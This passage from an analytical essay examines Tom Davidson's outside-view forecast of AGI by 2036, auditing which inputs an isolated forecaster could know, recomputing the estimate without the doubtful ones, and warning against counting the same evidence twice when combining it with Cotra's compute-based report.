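Another objection is hindsight. The works he cites for that belief, Sutton's 2019 essay and a 2020 OpenAI paper on how language models improve with scale, both appeared after deep learning had succeeded. If hand-written rules had produced the best AI of 2020, forecasters would probably be counting rules, and they could have drawn an equally impressive curve of their growth since the 1950s. This kind of selection probably also raises the forecast. Investors put a lot of money into whatever has just worked, so the input that looks important in hindsight is usually growing faster than normal, which puts more trials into the next few years.

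### An audit of the inputs

In an appendix to the report, Davidson allows the hermit to know that a serious research field has pursued AGI since 1956, that science has produced many impressive technologies, and that most experts consider AGI possible in principle. Davidson excludes AI's methods and achievements, estimates of the computation AGI needs, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, and researchers' opinions about timing. He even excludes the modest observation, made in 2021, that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because existing systems were still some way from it.

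The table applies those rules to the inputs of the compute forecast.

| Input | Where it comes from | Could the hermit have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Years without AGI | The calendar | Yes |
| Past computation | The yearly messages | Yes |
| Belief that computation drives progress | Sutton and OpenAI, 2019–2020 | No |
| Largest run as the series to count | Ease of measurement, and a hypothesis about single systems | The figures, but not the hypothesis |
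| Equal chance for each 1% increase | An economic model of research in general | Yes, if he accepts computation as the input |
| Chance of 1/300 in the first year | The record of other technologies | Yes, as general background |
| X, the exchange rate between research and computation | Progress on ImageNet | No |
| Brain's computing power | Carlsmith's report | No |
| Computation used by evolution | Cotra's draft report | No |
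| Start in 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop | Yes |
| Start at 10²¹ FLOP | The brain estimate | No |
| Future price of computation | Cotra's draft report | A trend, but not her projection |
| Future spending | Recent AI budgets and Cotra's draft report | Partly |
| Initial weight on each unit | Davidson's intuition | Only by sharing that intuition |

"General background" covers a lot. Open Philanthropy's summary of the report mentions the 1969 moon landing and gene editing with CRISPR to show what research fields can achieve, and nobody isolated since 1956 would have heard of either. The hermit is therefore someone who knows a good deal about the modern world but nothing about how AI works. That is reasonable, since the purpose is to set aside knowledge of AI. But the entries marked "No" would still be "No" for this person, because they are facts or theories about AI and what it requires.

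Davidson admits to the most serious breaches. He says that his method of estimating X is "not strictly allowed", but defends it by saying that he uses the ImageNet result only as a light anchor. He also writes that his use of the brain and evolution "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report". The resulting rules are odd, because they let the hermit use a speculative total for the computation in every animal nervous system that ever existed, but not the fairly safe observation that the AI systems of 2021 were far from AGI.

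Open Philanthropy's summary also defends the biological anchors on the grounds that both assumptions would have been "salient and natural ones to make in 1956", before anyone knew how much computation particular tasks would take. This is plausible for the general idea of comparing a computer with a brain, but less plausible for the figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which comes from a report written in 2020.

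The exact brain estimate matters little, however. If the largest run costs $1 billion by 2036, the evolutionary anchor gives a 16% chance of AGI by then. Changing the estimate to 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second moves this only to 15% or 17%. Ignoring all failures below a threshold matters much more. It requires the hermit to believe that nobody could develop AGI with less computation than a brain uses in two weeks, which McCarthy would have rejected because he thought existing computers were fast enough.

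Some inside knowledge also reaches the hermit through the inputs he is allowed. Davidson notes that rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is evidence of impressive progress, and that his rules don't model this evidence. Rising budgets are also some evidence that recent systems looked promising, which would give the hermit a reason to raise his forecast by more than the extra trials the money bought would justify.

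Forecasters can't isolate themselves from what they already know, either. Davidson sometimes adjusted the inputs until the resulting probabilities also looked reasonable, a procedure philosophers call reflective equilibrium. He made these judgments in 2021, after seeing GPT-3, which could have pushed his forecast up. He also knew that decades of research had not produced AGI, which could have led him to choose too low a first-trial probability and then count the same failures against AGI again.

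### How much the doubtful inputs change

The combined estimate can be recalculated without the inputs that fail the audit. Each row below keeps the initial 10% weight on AGI being impossible, assumes a $1 billion run by 2036, and updates the weights to reflect that AGI had not arrived by 2020. Calculated by hand, the first row comes to 7.3%, close to Davidson's published 7.5%.

| Version of the combined estimate | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
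|---|---|
| Davidson's central inputs | 7.3% |
| The same, but the evolutionary anchor counts failures from 1956 | 5.8% |
| No biological anchors, with their weight moved to the conversion from research, X = 5 | 5.8% |
| The same, X = 1 | 6.1% |
| The same, X = 10 | 5.0% |
| No computation, with its weight split between years and researchers | 5.1% |
| Calendar years only | 3.7% |

With the biological anchors removed and X at 5, computation adds only 0.7 percentage points to an estimate based on years and researchers, so the objection to counting computation at all has little effect on the answer. The value of X hardly matters either. A low X makes AGI more likely by 2036, but it also makes the absence of AGI by 2020 more surprising, so the compute rule loses more of its weight.

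The late start has a larger effect. Keeping both anchors but counting all failures since 1956 lowers the estimate by 1.5 points, as much as removing the anchors. The most doubtful item in the audit is therefore the claim that failures before about 2016 are not evidence of how hard AGI is. Criticizing only the choice of unit does not address that claim.

These differences are small for the combined estimate, but the other units do not moderate the estimate of 15% for computation alone. Methods with a late start have half the weight in that estimate and contribute nearly two-thirds of the 15%.

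### Do years need a theory too?

Defenders of the compute count can reply that every unit assumes some theory of what drives progress. Counting calendar years assumes that one year is worth as much as another. If every AI laboratory closed for a decade, the count would still include ten failed attempts. Davidson limits this problem by treating the calendar estimate as right for a field whose research workforce grows at a typical rate, but that is also an assumption about what drives progress. When he weighs the three units, he counts it in favor of researchers and computation that they use more information about the effort, and against them that they require more speculation. He considers these two points about equally important.

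This reply shows that no unit is neutral, but some units still suit an outside view better than others. An outside view needs comparable cases, and people have recorded how many years many other projects took. One could also estimate how many researchers worked on them. But there is almost no record of how many doublings of computation an ambitious technology usually takes, because people developed technologies like antibiotics and airplanes mostly without computers. The compute forecast therefore has to get its first-trial probability either by converting research into computation or from biology, and both use knowledge the hermit was supposed to lack.

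The same gap makes the method hard to check. Davidson would like to collect the developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and see how well his approach would have predicted them. That could test a forecast based on counting years, but it would be almost no help in testing one based on computation, since very few of those developments had a training run to measure.

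A second reply is that belief in computation predates deep learning. Moravec argued in 1976 that AI mostly needed more powerful machines, so the theory wasn't invented to explain the success of GPT-3. This doesn't fully answer the charge of selection, because McCarthy defended the opposite theory in the same month, and forecasters now cite Moravec partly because later events supported his view. Someone judging between the two theories in 1976 might have given computation half the weight, which is more than the 30% Davidson gives it.

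But Moravec's argument doesn't support Davidson's count from 1956, because it implies that the early doublings of computation had no chance of success. The hermit therefore can't easily use it to defend computation as the unit and still count from 1956. The argument is a reason to start counting later, from a point that depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power.

The third reply is that computation receives only part of the weight and loses some of it when AGI fails to arrive. The loss is large for a rule that starts in 1956 with X at 1, but small in Davidson's central estimate, where the three compute rules together fall from 30% to 28%. They fall so little because the evolutionary anchor, which starts late, gains weight while the other two lose it. Updating on failure therefore favors the compute rule that uses the most inside knowledge over those that take the whole record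 into account.

### The reviewers and the choice of comparison

Four academics reviewed the full report: the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the computer scientist Joe Halpern, and the economist Robin Hanson, who had questioned Moravec in 1998. One complaint in the reviews was that the final figure is too precise for the judgments behind it. Another was that a single probability cannot represent this much uncertainty. Neither complaint implies that 8% is too high or too low. Davidson also gives a range of 1% to 18%, but he chose its ends by judgment too.

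Hájek and Strasser also pointed out a connection with the reference class problem in philosophy, and a footnote in Open Philanthropy's older copy of the report thanks them for it. Any event belongs to many classes of similar events, whose frequencies can be very different. A 60-year-old cyclist who smokes is in both the class of cyclists and the class of smokers, and an insurer who looked at only one would misjudge the risk. Collecting more data on each class doesn't settle which one to use.

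AGI has the same difficulty. Open Philanthropy's summary gives the four classes Davidson used for the calendar estimate, with what each implies.

| Class | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible goals of a serious research field | At least 1% | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 9% | Some |
| Other exciting technologies under development | At most 9% | Little |
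| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | Least |

The first class consists of rapid successes. For example, physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930 but had built an atomic bomb by 1945. The summary states that its list has a selection bias, and Davidson draws only a loose conclusion from it. He thinks the probability of AGI within the first 50 years of effort should be at least 5%, which requires a first-year chance of about 1/1000.

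The third class is a check on excessive optimism. If membership of a serious field gave AGI a high probability, the same argument would apply to many other ambitious projects, and the forecaster would have to predict more breakthroughs than recent decades have produced.

The second class is the most revealing for the objection about computation. Davidson counts two transformative developments in the past 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, so the bare frequency is one in 5,000 years. If he used that as the first-year chance, the probability of AGI by 2036 would be about 0.3%. But he assumes that such a development is twice as likely in a year when technology improves by 2% as in a year when it improves by 1%. Because technology now improves much faster than it did in ancient times, this assumption raises the chance for 1957 to between 1/130 and 1/40, roughly 40 to 125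 times the bare frequency.

This adjustment is sensible, but it has the same form as counting computation. In both cases the forecaster names an input that drives success, observes that it is growing faster than before, and gives recent years more weight. A critic who rejects the compute count because it contains a theory would have to reject this adjustment too, and would be left with an estimate of one chance in 5,000 a year.

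Open Philanthropy's older copy lists other classes that the reviewers suggested, including the time from the first conception of a technology to its realization, hard business problems, and ancient ambitions such as immortality, soothsaying and turning lead into gold. Davidson says he doesn't know what probabilities these would give. A rough calculation gives very different results for two of the reviewers' examples, even though both belong to the first class. Computers took about a century to get from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. If AGI had even odds of arriving within a century of its first conception, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 9%. Flight took more than 2,000 years from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, which gives less than 1%. Neither figure deserves much trust, because each treats one case as typical.

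The distinction between inside and outside views therefore can't support the simplest form of the objection. Davidson does at least three different things under the name "outside view". He takes frequencies from other technologies, extends trends in research and computation, and leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do. Strictly, only the first is forecasting from comparable cases, and Davidson acknowledges that he is slightly stretching the term.

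Separating these activities makes the objection more specific and easier to answer. A forecaster can extend a trend in computation without a theory of AI, but needs one to treat the trend as a series of chances to build AGI. Accepting that theory depends on the evidence that computation drives progress, which is good for some fields and thin for general intelligence. Calling the theory an inside view doesn't make it false, and leaving out evidence doesn't make a forecast better. Davidson gives the example of predicting when the next iPhone will go on sale from the intervals between past iPhones, which would be pointless once Apple has announced the date.

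### Counting the same evidence twice

It still matters where each piece of evidence entered, because Davidson intends his result as a starting point for readers to adjust using evidence he left out. That evidence includes Cotra's forecast of how much computation transformative AI will need and when people will be able to afford it. Davidson advises readers who find her report convincing to move toward its probabilities. But his starting point already includes some of her report. Her draft supplied his history of computing prices, his forecast that prices would fall another hundredfold by 2036, his $100 billion spending case, and the figure for evolution. Both reports also use Carlsmith's work on the brain.

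Suppose a reader decides that all the evidence about biology and the computation AGI needs should triple the odds of AGI by 2036 (the chance that it arrives divided by the chance that it doesn't). The result depends on which estimate the reader starts from.

| Starting point | Before the adjustment | After tripling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Years and researchers only | 5.1% | 14% |
| Computation included, biological anchors left out | 5.8% | 16% |
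| Davidson's full estimate | 7.3% | 19% |

The third row counts the biological evidence twice, once in the anchors and again in the adjustment. This adds more than three percentage points to the second row's figure without any new information. If the tripling also includes the reader's reasons for thinking that computation drives progress, the second row counts those reasons twice, and the first row is the right one to use.

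Averaging the two forecasts causes a milder version of the problem. If a reader weights Davidson's and Cotra's estimates equally, reasoning about computation has about 64% of the influence, because compute rules also make up 28% of Davidson's weights in 2020. The reader may think it has only half.

Because the two forecasts share inputs, they can also be wrong together. If computation became only ten times cheaper by 2036 instead of a hundred times, the evolutionary anchor's probability would fall from 16% to 13%, and Cotra's dates would move later. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker support than agreement between forecasts with separate data. This also applies within Davidson's report. Davidson takes some reassurance from the similar results of the biological anchors and his conversion from research, but both methods use the same price history and spending forecasts.

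Growth in effort can also be counted twice. The calendar estimate starts from a judgment about how often ambitious projects succeed. Someone who made that judgment while expecting AI to attract unusually large amounts of money and talent has already allowed for rapid growth, and would count it again by measuring progress in researchers or computation instead of years. Davidson says he tried to avoid this, and he advises readers who didn't avoid it to put more weight on the calendar estimate.

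Evidence that lowers the forecast can be double counted in the same way. Davidson's online calculator lets a user rule out AGI before a chosen date. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, ruling it out until the end of 2028 roughly halves the chance of AGI by 2036. A user who chose that date because current systems seem too limited has already counted those limitations and shouldn't lower the forecast again for them.

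The simplest precaution is to choose a starting estimate that suits the forecast to be added later. A reader who plans to add a forecast based on compute requirements should start from an estimate based only on years and researchers. A reader who starts from Davidson's full estimate should adjust it only for what the other forecast adds, such as measurements of how performance improves with scale, and not for the brain, evolution or the price of chips, which the estimate already includes.
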